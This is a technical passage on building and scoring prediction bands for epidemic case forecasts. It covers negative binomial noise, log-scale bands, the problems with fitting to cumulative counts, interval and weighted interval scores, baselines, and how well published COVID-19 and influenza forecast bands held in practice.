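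The model may also be wrong. If the cumulative count of the example outbreak grows exponentially at 0.05 a day, it will add 419 cases in the first week, within the band of 245 to 455. Over 28 days it will add 3,055, far above the upper limit of 2,216. A forecaster who thinks steady exponential growth is plausible should not publish that 28-day band, even though it was calculated correctly.

Early data may not show which model is right. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) tests this on epidemics simulated with a model whose extra parameter, the fractional order, gives it a memory of its past. With Poisson counts, this parameter was identifiable only from the peak of the epidemic onwards. With k = 10, it was not reliably identifiable even when the data covered the peak. A forecaster can allow for a wrong model by combining several, but this helps less when all of them miss the same turn.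 *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson, 2024) reports that coverage of 95% bands fell below 50% while waves were growing, among forecasts that came in many cases from experienced teams.

### When to use a logarithmic scale

The bands in the table extend equally far above and below the forecast. That is a good approximation over a week but a poor one over a month, because growth compounds. If the growth rate is 1.96 standard deviations above zero, about 0.039 a day, the outbreak adds 2,597 cases in 28 days, which is 1,197 more than the expected 1,400. If it is equally far below zero, the outbreak adds 833, which is 567 fewer. A symmetric band from the growth rate alone would run from 604 to 2,196, which is too low at both ends. If the growth rate's standard deviation were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the symmetric band's lower limit would be about −200 cases.

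A band that is symmetric on the logarithmic scale avoids this. The forecaster multiplies and divides the expected number of new cases by the same factor, instead of adding and subtracting the same number. For 28 days, the standard deviation of 416 is 0.297 of the expected 1,400, so the factor is e^(1.96 × 0.297) = 1.79 and the band runs from about 780 to 2,510. For seven days, the same method gives 259 to 473, close to the 245 to 455 given by adding and subtracting. It seems sensible to switch to the logarithmic scale once the standard deviation exceeds about a quarter of the expected number.

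The forecaster should apply the factor of 1.79 only to new cases and then add the 1,000 known cases, which don't have the same uncertainty. The logarithmic method also fails for very small counts. If the forecast for a district is two cases next week, zero is plausible, but dividing two by any factor cannot give a lower limit of zero. In that case the forecaster can read the limits directly from the negative binomial distribution.

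Some statistical models produce lopsided bands without any such adjustment. *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models* (2020) used such a model to forecast cumulative COVID-19 deaths in the United States 17 days ahead. The forecast was 96,876, and the band ran from 86,157 to 118,323, twice as far above the forecast as below it. The observed count of 104,383 fell within the band, although the model's curve had begun to be inaccurate a few days earlier.

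### Why fits to cumulative counts give narrow bands

Forecasting a cumulative count is legitimate, but fitting a curve to past cumulative counts causes problems because each day's error carries over into every later total. If two weeks of data follow one high Monday, that Monday's error raises fifteen totals, which can then look like fifteen separate pieces of evidence for a higher curve.

Suppose someone fits a straight line to fifteen cumulative counts from an outbreak that adds 50 cases a day on average, with k = 10. The standard formula gives an error of about 1.1 in the estimated number of cases per day, but the real error is about 4.9, so a nominal 95% interval for the daily average contains the true value only about a third of the time. For the total seven days later, the same formulas give a 95% band that extends about 50 cases either side of the line, but the noise in those seven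 days alone requires 90 cases either side.

In simulated epidemics, King and colleagues found that the same fault affected the estimate of reporting noise. They recovered the true amount of noise when they fitted the model to new cases, but found far too little when they fitted it to cumulative counts, because a running total is so smooth. The mistake is hard to notice because the fitted curve passes close to every point, which a forecaster may take as a sign that the model is good.

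*Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* fits regression models to a cumulative series and estimates a dispersion of 0.11. Poisson counts have a dispersion of 1, and most daily case counts have more. The low estimate probably reflects the smoothness of running totals, since taken literally it would mean that measles cases have about one-ninth the variance of independent random events.

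King and colleagues also objected to deterministic models, in which the same starting values always produce the same epidemic. These models leave out chance in transmission, so a forecaster who uses one attributes every difference between curve and data to reporting error, and the band widens too slowly as the horizon grows. For Sierra Leone in 2014, they compared a deterministic model fitted to cumulative counts with a stochastic model, one that includes chance, fitted to weekly new cases. The stochastic model's band was much wider and spread out over time. They advise fitting models to new cases, never to cumulative counts, using stochastic models in most circumstances, and comparing simulations from the fitted model with the real data.

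That last comparison showed that reported cases in Guinea and Liberia changed more smoothly from week to week than cases simulated with their own model, so they advised some scepticism about its forecasts. A fit to cumulative counts would probably have hidden this mismatch.

### Other ways to set the width

A forecaster can avoid most of this theory by making the same seven-day forecast from many earlier dates, collecting the errors, and setting limits that would have contained 95% of them. These errors include the effects of noise, bad trends and reporting problems in whatever mixture the outbreak produced. In a growing outbreak, the forecaster should express each error as a percentage of the forecast number of new cases, because earlier errors came from smaller counts.

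Early in an outbreak, there are few past forecast errors to base the band on. If past and future errors behave alike, the next error falls between the smallest and largest of n earlier ones with probability (n − 1) / (n + 1). Nine non-overlapping weekly forecasts are therefore enough for an 80% band, but a 95% band needs 39, or about nine months of data. Overlapping forecasts give more errors, but neighbouring ones share most of their days, so each adds little information.

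Forecasters can also set the band's width from the scatter of past day-to-day changes, as a random walk with drift does. This model continues the average past change, and its uncertainty accumulates over the forecast. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) compares ten models on US data. The random walk's 95% bands covered 86% of later observations, while those of three S-shaped growth curves covered 12–14%. The random walk's bands were also seven to nine times as wide, which may reflect the real uncertainty but would make them of little use to a hospital.

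The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit on artificial data. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. It adds random noise to the fitted curve to make many artificial data sets, fits the model again to each, extends each new curve into the future, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these curves as a 95% prediction interval. As described, the method adds no noise to the future counts, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty of the curve, as a confidence interval does. In the example outbreak, this band would run from 295 to 405 for the next seven days and contain the actual count about 69% of the time. Adding a random negative binomial error to each future day would fix this.

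With Bayesian methods, the forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive, and updates it with the case counts. To make a band, a computer draws a growth rate from the updated distribution, calculates the expected cases for each day, draws a random count for each day, and adds up the counts. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the totals form the band. The band includes both noise and uncertainty about the trend, and it is lopsided when the distribution of totals is.

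Forecasters can sometimes calculate the distribution of future reported cases without random draws. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, do this for a model in which each infected person infects a random number of others. In one test, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and 20% of cases reported, the results closely matched simulations.

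The accuracy of Bayesian bands depends on the model and the priors. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 95% bands of 28-day forecasts for COVID-19 and influenza contained 97.7–99.6% of observations and the 50% bands contained 61–63%, so they were somewhat too wide. Bands that are too wide usually do less harm than bands that are too narrow, but they still do harm if a hospital keeps beds empty for an upper limit that is almost never reached.

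Karami and colleagues compared Bayesian and bootstrap forecasts on simulated epidemics, the 1918 influenza pandemic, the Bombay plague of 1896–97 and COVID-19. Neither method was best throughout. The Bayesian method was more accurate before the peak, particularly with uniform priors, which treat all values in a range as equally plausible, and it usually gave better intervals. The bootstrap method often had smaller errors in the central forecast and did well after the peak in real outbreaks. Its intervals were probably worse partly because it left out noise. In the simulated epidemics, the researchers also centred the priors on the true parameter values, which no forecaster knows in a real outbreak. The study is therefore better evidence about these two procedures than about Bayesian and frequentist statistics in general, as the researchers say.

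The crudest method is a flat "plus or minus 20%". For the next seven days of the example outbreak, it gives 280 to 420 new cases, which happens to be close to a correct 80% band, but it doesn't match at other horizons. The table shows how often several bands would contain the actual count if the outbreak behaved as the full calculation assumes, with k = 10 each day and a standard deviation of 0.02 in the growth rate.

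| Band for new cases | Holds at 7 days | Holds at 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% band, Poisson noise only | 51% | 14% |
| 95% band, negative binomial noise only | 91% | 33% |
| 95% band, growth rate only | 69% | 94% |
| 95% band by the rule published on day 0 | 95% | 56% |
| Flat 20% either side | 81% | 50% |
| 95% band, noise and growth rate | 95% | 95% |

A flat 20% band is even worse for the cumulative count. On day 7 it runs from 1,080 to 1,620 cases. The count would fall outside it only if the outbreak added fewer than 80 cases or more than 620 in the week, when the forecaster expects 350 with a standard deviation of 54. The count will almost always fall inside a band that wide, whatever method the forecaster used to produce the central forecast.

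## Scoring the result: what "within range" leaves out

Most people who check a short-term forecast look only at whether the later count fell inside the band. If it did, they call the forecast "within range" and count it as a success. As the flat 20% band shows, a pass can mean very little. The criterion still has advantages, and the scores that statisticians prefer lack some of them.

### What speaks for the criterion

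Anyone with the published forecast range and the published count can apply the criterion in seconds, without software or any knowledge of the forecaster's method. People who disagree about the forecaster will still agree on whether 1,250 lies between 1,225 and 1,345.

Coverage, the share of forecast bands that contain the later count, tests calibration when measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster's 80% bands do so only 55 times in 100, they are too narrow. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of US influenza forecasts, applies this test to 50% and 95% bands. The test needs far more forecasts than are available in the first weeks of an outbreak.

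Coverage has no units, so an analyst can pool forecasts for a town with five cases a week and a country with 5,000. It is also robust, because a wildly wrong forecast counts as only one miss, whereas a few very bad forecasts can heavily influence the average of other scores. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) left out less than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because these had an excessive influence on the average. They did so to illustrate their method, and say that a regular evaluation should usually include such forecasts.

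If the forecaster has published many quantiles, the analyst can refine the test by dividing each forecast into ten equally likely ranges and recording which one the count fell into. If the forecasts are calibrated, each range receives about a tenth of the counts. Too many counts in the two outermost ranges mean the bands are too narrow, and too few mean they are too wide. If the counts pile up at one end, the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, which the coverage of a single band does not show.

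### How a band can pass by being wide

A forecaster can raise coverage to 100% by widening the bands. Pathak and Chakraborty (2026), in *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics*, compared methods on several diseases, including COVID-19 in Belgium. One method, GpGp, models counts from nearby places and dates as correlated. Its 95% bands for daily cases in Brussels and the Belgian provinces contained 100% of the later counts at 30, 60 and 90 days ahead. The bands for the 30-day forecasts averaged about 6,800 cases wide. Antwerp had the highest average count, about 880 cases a day over the whole data set, so a health official there would have learned almost nothing from a band that wide.

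Forecasts can be worthless even when their coverage exactly matches the nominal level. For example, a forecaster could get 80% coverage from 80% bands by publishing a band of zero to a million cases in four weeks out of five and a band of zero to one case in the fifth.

A list of hits and misses also leaves out the size of each miss. If the upper limit is 400, counts of 401 and 600 are both misses, but a hospital could easily cope with the first error and might run out of beds with the second.

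### The interval score

The interval score combines the width of a band with the size of any miss. For a band from l to u, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (number of cases by which the count falls outside the band),

where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the band. Lower scores are better. For an 80% band α is 0.2, so each case outside the band costs 10 points. For a 95% band α is 0.05 and each case costs 40, because a forecaster who claims more certainty should pay more for being wrong.

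Suppose two forecasters publish 80% bands for the number of new cases in the example outbreak over the next seven days. Band A runs from 320 to 400 and band B from 100 to 900. Each band's score is its width plus 10 points for every case by which the count falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If there are 410 cases, only band B contains the count, but band A has the better score: 80 + 10 × 10 = 180, compared with 800 for band B. If there are 600 cases, band A scores 80 + 10 × 200 = 2,080 and band B still scores 800. Band A has the better score for any count from 249 to 471, including many outside the band.

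The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the band they believe. If a forecaster raises the upper limit of an 80% band by one case, the width grows by 1, and the penalty falls by 10 whenever the count lies above the band. The change lowers the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of such a count is more than 10%, and raises it if the chance is less. The same argument applies to the lower limit. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should therefore leave exactly 10% on each side, as an 80% band claims to do. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest forecasts in this way proper. The "within range" criterion is not proper, since a forecaster who wants only hits should always widen the band.

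The full calculation of noise and growth in the example outbreak gave an expected 350 new cases with a standard deviation of 54, so the 80% band runs from 281 to 419. If the calculation is right, the three bands perform as follows.

| 80% band for new cases | Holds | Score if 410 come | Score if 600 come | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band A, 320 to 400 | 54% | 180 | 2,080 | about 230 |
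| Band B, 100 to 900 | 100% | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Full calculation, 281 to 419 | 80% | 138 | 1,948 | about 190 |

Band A is overconfident, but on average it is a much better forecast than band B. A count of 600 would be nearly five standard deviations above the expected number. It would show that the calculation was wrong and that the forecaster with the very wide band was right to be cautious.

Pathak and Chakraborty report the interval score under another name, the Winkler score. Their results for Belgium 30 days ahead include these five methods.

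| Method | 95% bands that held | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| GpGp | 100% | 6,796 |
| Prob-iTransformer | 98% | 1,228 |
| DeepAR | 93% | 762 |
| GCEN | 86% | 561 |
| STESN | 10% | 3,160 |

GCEN, one of three neural networks that Pathak and Chakraborty developed, had the best score even though its bands contained the observed value less often than they should have. STESN's bands were so narrow that they nearly always missed the observed value, yet its score was less than half of GpGp's.

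Low coverage can be a sign of poor forecasts, so Pathak and Chakraborty go too far in calling coverage a misleading measure. In their six-month forecasts of tuberculosis in Japan, DeepAR's 95% bands contained the observed values 94% of the time and scored 48. The bands of their own three models contained them only 41–63% of the time and scored worse, between 79 and 173.

Forecast bands that are too wide can score better than bands that are too narrow. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of two simulated epidemics from a neural network and a random simulation, both built on the same equations of disease spread. The simulation's 90% bands contained every count, while the network's contained 55% in one epidemic and 32% in the other. The simulation had better 80% interval scores, by 14% and 28%.

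### Several bands and the median

A single interval score depends on the level that the forecaster happened to choose, and it is the same for every count inside the band. In band B, a count of 110 scores as well as one of 500. The weighted interval score avoids both problems by averaging over several bands and the median forecast, m. With K bands and an observed count y, it is

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all K bands] / (K + ½).

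Multiplying by α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each case by which the count falls outside a band adds one point to the sum, whatever the band's level. Width counts for less in bands with a higher nominal level, because a 95% band has to be wide. Suppose the forecaster in the example outbreak publishes a median and three bands from the full calculation, and there are then 410 new cases.

| Part of the forecast | Error or interval score | Weight | Contribution |
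|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 350 | 60 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% band, 314 to 386 | 72 + 4 × 24 = 168 | 0.25 | 42.0 |
| 80% band, 281 to 419 | 138 | 0.1 | 13.8 |
| 95% band, 245 to 455 | 210 | 0.025 | 5.3 |

The contributions add up to 91, and dividing by 3.5 gives a weighted interval score of 26 cases. Bracher and colleagues show that the weighted interval score of a forecast without uncertainty equals its absolute error, so a forecaster who had published only the figure 350 would have scored 60.

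The score also splits into penalties for band width, under-prediction and over-prediction. In the example, width accounts for 10.6 points. Under-prediction, meaning that the count was above the median or above a band, accounts for 15.4, and over-prediction for none. A forecaster who sees under-prediction week after week should raise the forecasts. One whose score is almost entirely width could probably narrow the bands.

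| Forecast for the week | Score if 410 come | Score if 600 come |
|---|---|---|
| 350, with no bands | 60 | 250 |
| 350, with the three bands above | 26 | 201 |
| 350, with bands three times as wide | 40 | 120 |

Forecast hubs usually collect quantiles, and the same number is simpler to calculate from those. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* calculates a penalty for each quantile separately and averages the penalties. At the 90% quantile, which is 419 in the example, the penalty is 1.8 points for each case the count is above 419 and 0.2 points for each case it is below.

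Bracher and colleagues illustrate the split with two models that made one-week-ahead influenza forecasts in the 2016–17 US season. The 80% bands of one model, SARIMA, covered 88% of the observations, and those of the other, KCDE, covered all of them. By coverage alone, SARIMA was closer to the target. But the two models' bands were about equally wide, and SARIMA incurred larger penalties for its misses, so its average weighted interval score was worse, at 0.35 percentage points of doctor visits for influenza-like illness compared with 0.25 for KCDE. KCDE could have scored better still with narrower bands. Evaluations such as *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* and the tutorial *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* report both coverage and the weighted interval score, which seems to be the best practice.

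The weighted interval score gives a fairly mild penalty to forecasts that rule out what then happens. The older logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the observed outcome, so it is negative infinity if that probability was zero. Organisers of US influenza forecasting contests cut it off at −10, which made it improper. For some years they also gave credit for probability placed on values near the outcome, which resembles the "within range" idea and also made the score improper.

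The logarithmic score and the weighted interval score can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues imagine that 190 patients need beds when one forecast expected 60 and another expected 80 with a narrower spread. The logarithmic score favors the forecast of 60 because it gave slightly more probability to a count as high as 190. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favors the forecast of 80, by 88 to 104. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the forecast of 80 and 118 with the other, so the weighted interval score gives the more sensible ranking for planning beds. The logarithmic score may be the better choice where badly misjudging a single risk would do serious harm.

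Some users care only whether an error is small enough to cope with. *When are predictions useful?* proposes a version of the score that runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for a useless one. The analyst first sets the largest error the user can absorb. For 42 Maryland hospitals, this was the number of COVID-19 beds that each could add or remove before the forecast date. If a planner in the example outbreak can absorb an error of 100 cases and 410 cases occur, band A scores 0.18 and band B 0.8. If 600 occur, band A scores 1 and band B still scores 0.8. The score keeps the appeal of "within range", but the range depends on the user's needs instead of the forecaster's caution. However, the score is not proper, and the paper recommends it only for looking back on forecasts, not for competitions.

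### Scoring logarithms

The interval scores described so far measure errors in cases, so a large city or the peak of a wave can dominate the average. They also treat errors in the growth rate unevenly. Suppose daily cases in the example outbreak grow at 0.05 a day, from 50 on day 0 to 101 on day 14. A forecaster who assumed no growth expects 50 and is 51 cases too low. A forecaster who assumed 0.10 a day expects 203 and is 102 cases too high. Both misjudged the growth rate by 0.05, but the second forecaster's error in cases is twice as large.

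Bosse and colleagues suggest taking the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the count before scoring. The error is then 0.7 (14 days times 0.05) for both forecasters. Small errors on this scale are close to percentage errors, so 0.1 means about 10%.

Taking logarithms of the counts and limits before scoring can change which forecast scores better. If 250 cases are reported in the week that bands A and B cover, band A scores 80 + 10 × 70 = 780, slightly better than band B's 800 because lower scores are better. After taking logarithms, band B scores better, with 2.20 against band A's 2.69, because 250 is proportionally far below band A's lower limit of 320.

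The same happened when Bosse and colleagues used logarithms to rescore real forecasts, made by seven models for COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. Several models changed rank, although the hub's combined forecast remained first on both scales. Without logarithms, the largest penalties came when forecasters expected cases to keep rising after a peak. Failing to foresee a rise from low numbers counted for more with logarithms.

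The choice between absolute and proportional error depends on the purpose. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and for someone allocating beds or staff that is plainly right. Proportional error is more informative for judging whether a forecaster understands how fast a disease is spreading, especially early in an outbreak, when counts are still small. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both.

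Zero has no logarithm, so analysts who score forecasts on a logarithmic scale usually add 1 to every count and every forecast limit. Even then, a band that starts at zero becomes extremely wide on that scale, which worsened the score of the European hub's baseline forecast. An analyst who takes the logarithm of the score, instead of the counts and forecasts, no longer has a proper score. In a simulation where the true standard deviation was 1, forecasters did best with the logged score by claiming 0.9.

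In a paper, "log scale" can refer to logarithms of scores rather than of counts. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, takes the logarithm of the ratio between a model's score and the baseline's. Negative values mean that the model beat the baseline, but the scores are still calculated from errors in the original units.

### The baseline forecast

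An interval score of 180 means little by itself, because it would be excellent for a country with 50,000 cases a week and poor for a village. The simplest way to account for this is to score a baseline forecast on the same dates and divide the forecaster's average score by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means that the forecaster did better than the baseline. Most baselines repeat the last week's count, with a band based on how much past counts have changed from week to week.

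Such baselines are hard to beat. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), the naive forecast, which assumes no change, had an average weighted interval score of 22.3 over 5,060 real-time forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. A model that fits a smooth curve to recent data scored 30, about a third worse. A combination of many models, which the paper treats as the standard to match, scored 19.6, only 12% better than the naive forecast.

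Rama and colleagues' two models easily beat the baseline on simulated epidemics but did worse than it on real data. On weekly deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave, the neural network's weighted interval score was 2.6 times the baseline's, and the random simulation's was 3.9 times. Both models overestimated deaths during the rise and around the peak, by a factor of about two at one week ahead and four to seven at three or four weeks. The result shows why a test on simulated data, where the model's equations are true by construction, cannot replace a comparison with a baseline on real counts. It does not show that epidemic models in general are worse than no model, because Rama and colleagues deliberately left out lockdowns and changes in behaviour.

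*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares prices on Polymarket, a betting site, with simple statistical forecasts of influenza and measles in the United States. The markets did worse, even though traders could respond to reports that appeared after the statistical forecasts were made. The measles baseline was a standard time-series model fitted to cumulative counts. Depending on the version the software selected, it may have modelled the change from week to week, which would avoid much of the trouble that running totals cause.

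The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast is judged good. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs and found that the choice greatly affected how good the other forecasts appeared. A flat line is a weak baseline during steady exponential growth, when continuing last week's growth rate would be a fairer comparison.

When forecasters skip some weeks, their average scores are not comparable. Scores tend to be lower when there are few cases, so a team that took part only in quiet weeks would look good. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* deals with this by comparing each pair of forecasts only on the dates they share. It takes the ratio of their average scores, then averages the ratios over all opponents.

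### Why cumulative counts flatter everyone

Suppose that on day 0 of the example outbreak, when the cumulative total is 1,000 cases, someone forecasts no new cases and puts a band of plus or minus 25% around that total, from 750 to 1,250. The outbreak adds 50 cases a day, so the total reaches the upper limit on day 5. The forecast stays within range for all five days, even though there were 250 new cases. In an outbreak with 10,000 past cases and the same 50 new ones a day, it would stay within range for 50 days.

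The forecast counts as correct because its band is a percentage of cases that were already known. The lower half of the band, from 750 to 1,000, covers outcomes that could occur only if the ministry withdrew cases. Percentage errors on the cumulative count also look small, and taking logarithms does not fix this. If there are 1,000 known cases and a forecaster expects 125 new ones but 250 occur, the log error is 0.69 for new cases but only 0.11 for the cumulative count.

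The interval score is less affected by this, because subtracting the known 1,000 cases from both limits and from the count changes neither the width of the band nor the size of a miss. If the forecast of no new cases has an 80% band, it scores 500 on day 5, while the band in the forecaster's posted record, 1,225 to 1,345, scores 120 (lower is better).

A poor baseline can still make a cumulative forecast look better than it is. A baseline that repeats the latest cumulative count implies that the outbreak has stopped, and on day 5 it is wrong by 250 cases. A forecaster who expected 450 new cases, nearly twice the true number, is wrong by 200 and beats that baseline. A baseline that repeats the latest number of new cases has no error on that day.

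An error on one day stays in every later total, so the longer horizons can dominate an average of cumulative scores. Bracher and colleagues therefore advise looking at the scores for each horizon separately.

The forecaster should therefore score new cases, preferably as weekly totals, which smooth out the weekend dip. Subtracting the count at the forecast origin converts a published cumulative forecast to new cases. The day 5 forecast in the example record becomes 284 new cases, with an 80% band from 225 to 345. The baseline becomes 250, with a band from 190 to 310.

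If 250 new cases come, both bands contain the count, and both have an interval score of 120 because they are equally wide. The forecast's median is off by 34 cases, or 14%, while the baseline's is exact. The weighted interval score, calculated from the median and one band, is 19 for the forecast and 8 for the baseline. If the outbreak instead grows exponentially and brings 284 new cases, both bands still contain the count, but the forecast scores 8 and the baseline 19.

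## How often published bands have held

In the first weeks of an outbreak, there are too few results to test whether a forecaster's bands are calibrated, but readers can look up how often other forecasters' bands contained the later case counts in similar conditions. For 95% bands, that share has ranged from less than a quarter to almost 100%, depending mostly on how far ahead the forecast was and how quickly cases were changing.

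### US case forecasts in 2020 and 2021

The largest evaluation, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly new cases from 24 teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The teams made the forecasts between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead, with 50%, 80% and 95% bands. The forecasts are labeled state-level in the abstract, but 9.4 million were for counties, 280,132 for states and territories, and 5,136 for the whole country.

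Most teams' 95% bands held much less than 95% of the time, and the worst held 23% of the time. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% bands that held at least 90% of the time at the national, state and county levels. Its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, which were two of the hardest periods to forecast. No team's 50% bands held more than 36% of the time at any geographic scale.

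The bands failed mostly when cases were rising. Coverage of the 95% bands fell below 50% as the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave were building. In November 2020, coverage fell this low even for the one-week-ahead forecasts of the hub's ensemble, which took the median of all the teams' forecasts at each quantile and was usually among the most reliable. After further failures, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported count fell outside the ensemble's 95% band in most places at every horizon.

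Teams generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. They often expected a slower rise or fall than occurred. When an outbreak is growing, cases are therefore more likely to exceed a band's upper limit than to fall below its lower one.

Faulty data do not seem to explain the failures. The results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues repeated part of the analysis without the weeks whose counts the authorities had later revised, and again without weeks that contained obvious outliers.

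The detailed results do not support the abstract's statement that most case forecasts beat the naive baseline. Only seven of 22 models beat it for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The baseline used the latest weekly count as its central forecast, which was bound to be wrong whenever cases were rising or falling quickly. The baseline still beat most teams in those phases because its bands were wider.

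The 9.7 million forecasts are weaker evidence than 9.7 million independent forecasts would be, because many of them failed together. When a wave arrived, most teams missed it across thousands of neighbouring counties and at all four forecast horizons. The evaluation covers one disease in one country over about a year and a half, with only a few large waves. It shows convincingly that COVID-19 case forecasts were overconfident in 2020 and 2021, but it provides less evidence about other outbreaks.

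### The overconfidence factor

Coverage can make a serious failure look mild. A 95% band that holds 85% of the time seems only slightly worse than promised, but it misses three times as often as it should. The overconfidence factor makes this visible by comparing actual misses with expected ones:

overconfidence factor = (1 − coverage) / (1 − nominal level).

A 95% band that holds 85% of the time misses 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%, a factor of 3. The factor is 1 for perfectly calibrated bands and below 1 for bands that are too wide. A hospital that prepares for the upper limit of a band can use this factor to see how much more often it will be underprepared than it had planned for.

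Between June 2020 and March 2021, the US hub regularly received one-week-ahead forecasts of cumulative COVID-19 deaths from 20 models for nearly every state, roughly 2,000 forecasts per model. Outcomes typically fell outside the models' 95% and 98% bands 3 to 10 times as often as they should have, and in many cases more than 10 times as often. A 95% band that misses 3 times as often as it should covers 85% of outcomes, and one that misses 10 times as often covers 50%. The models with the narrowest bands were not the more accurate ones.

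Factors can be compared only between bands with the same nominal level. A band that always misses has a factor of 20 at the 95% level and 2 at the 50% level.

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on the forecast, the coverage also shows how much wider the bands should have been.

| 95% bands that held | Overconfidence factor | Width needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | Unchanged |
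| 85% | 3 | 1.4 times as wide |
| 75% | 5 | 1.7 times as wide |
| 50% | 10 | 2.9 times as wide |
| 23% | 15 | 6.7 times as wide |

In the example outbreak, the full calculation of noise and growth gave a 95% band of 245 to 455 new cases for the next seven days. If that band were as overconfident as the US bands in growth phases, it would have to run from about 45 to 655 to contain the actual count 95% of the time. This correction is crude because it widens the band equally on both sides, and errors in a growing epidemic are not centred on the forecast. The lower limit should probably move less and the upper limit more.

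### The German and Polish hub

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) tested 13 teams' forecasts of weekly cases and deaths during the second wave. The researchers preregistered the evaluation four days before the first forecasts. They focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because new restrictions would affect these less than longer-range ones. A team that submitted in all ten weeks made ten one-week forecasts and nine two-week forecasts for each country. The table shows how many of the 95% bands for new cases held.

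| Forecast | Germany, 1 week | Poland, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ensemble of the teams | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Basic baseline | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Baseline that extrapolates the trend | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ITWW-county_repro, a single model | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The ensemble's bands held about as often as those of the two baselines, but its one-week forecasts were better because they were closer to the counts or had narrower bands. Its average weighted interval score (lower is better) for German cases at one week was 8,094, compared with 12,998 for the basic baseline. At two weeks the advantage had almost disappeared in Germany (25,017 compared with 25,543) but not in Poland.

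On almost every forecast date, the 95% bands of at least two models overlapped very little or not at all. Two bands that do not overlap cannot both contain the count, so at least one forecaster had to miss. Readers can check for this before any later data arrive, and if the bands do not overlap, at least some of the forecasters are too sure of themselves.

Forecasters also had to deal with changes in testing. In the week ending 7 November, reported German cases rose more slowly than almost every model had expected. Laboratories were nearing their capacity, testing rules were changing and a partial lockdown had begun. Germany's public health institute later warned that the following week's counts could be compared with earlier ones only to a limited extent. Some of the misses may therefore have had little to do with how the virus was spreading.

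In the first ten weeks, ensembles did well, particularly in coverage, but did not clearly beat the best single models. Wolffram, whose thesis includes a further study of the hub in early 2021, concludes that ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than individual models. Combining models seems safer in any case, because forecasters don't know in advance which single model will do best.

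### Recent winters

Some recent forecasts have a much better record. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, assessed forecasts that the UK Health Security Agency had sent to hospital managers and officials. Each week the agency forecast daily hospital admissions for influenza and COVID-19 over the next 14 days, for England, its regions and local health areas. The 90% bands often contained close to 90% of the later counts, for both diseases and at all three geographic scales. The 50% bands often contained more than half, so they were slightly too wide.

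The winter was mostly an easy test because COVID-19 admissions changed slowly throughout. Influenza admissions changed faster, and coverage dropped in mid-November when they rose earlier than expected. The agency then paused its forecasts over Christmas and New Year, as it had agreed with users, and influenza peaked during the pause. The models performed poorly when Kennedy and colleagues later ran them for the missing weeks. The published coverage therefore leaves out the weeks when the bands were most likely to fail.

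A band can hold even when the forecaster has little idea whether admissions are about to rise or fall. The agency also forecast whether admissions would rise by at least 20% over two weeks, fall by at least 20%, or change by less. For England as a whole, the outcome it considered most likely was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19. For COVID-19 in local areas, it was correct 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

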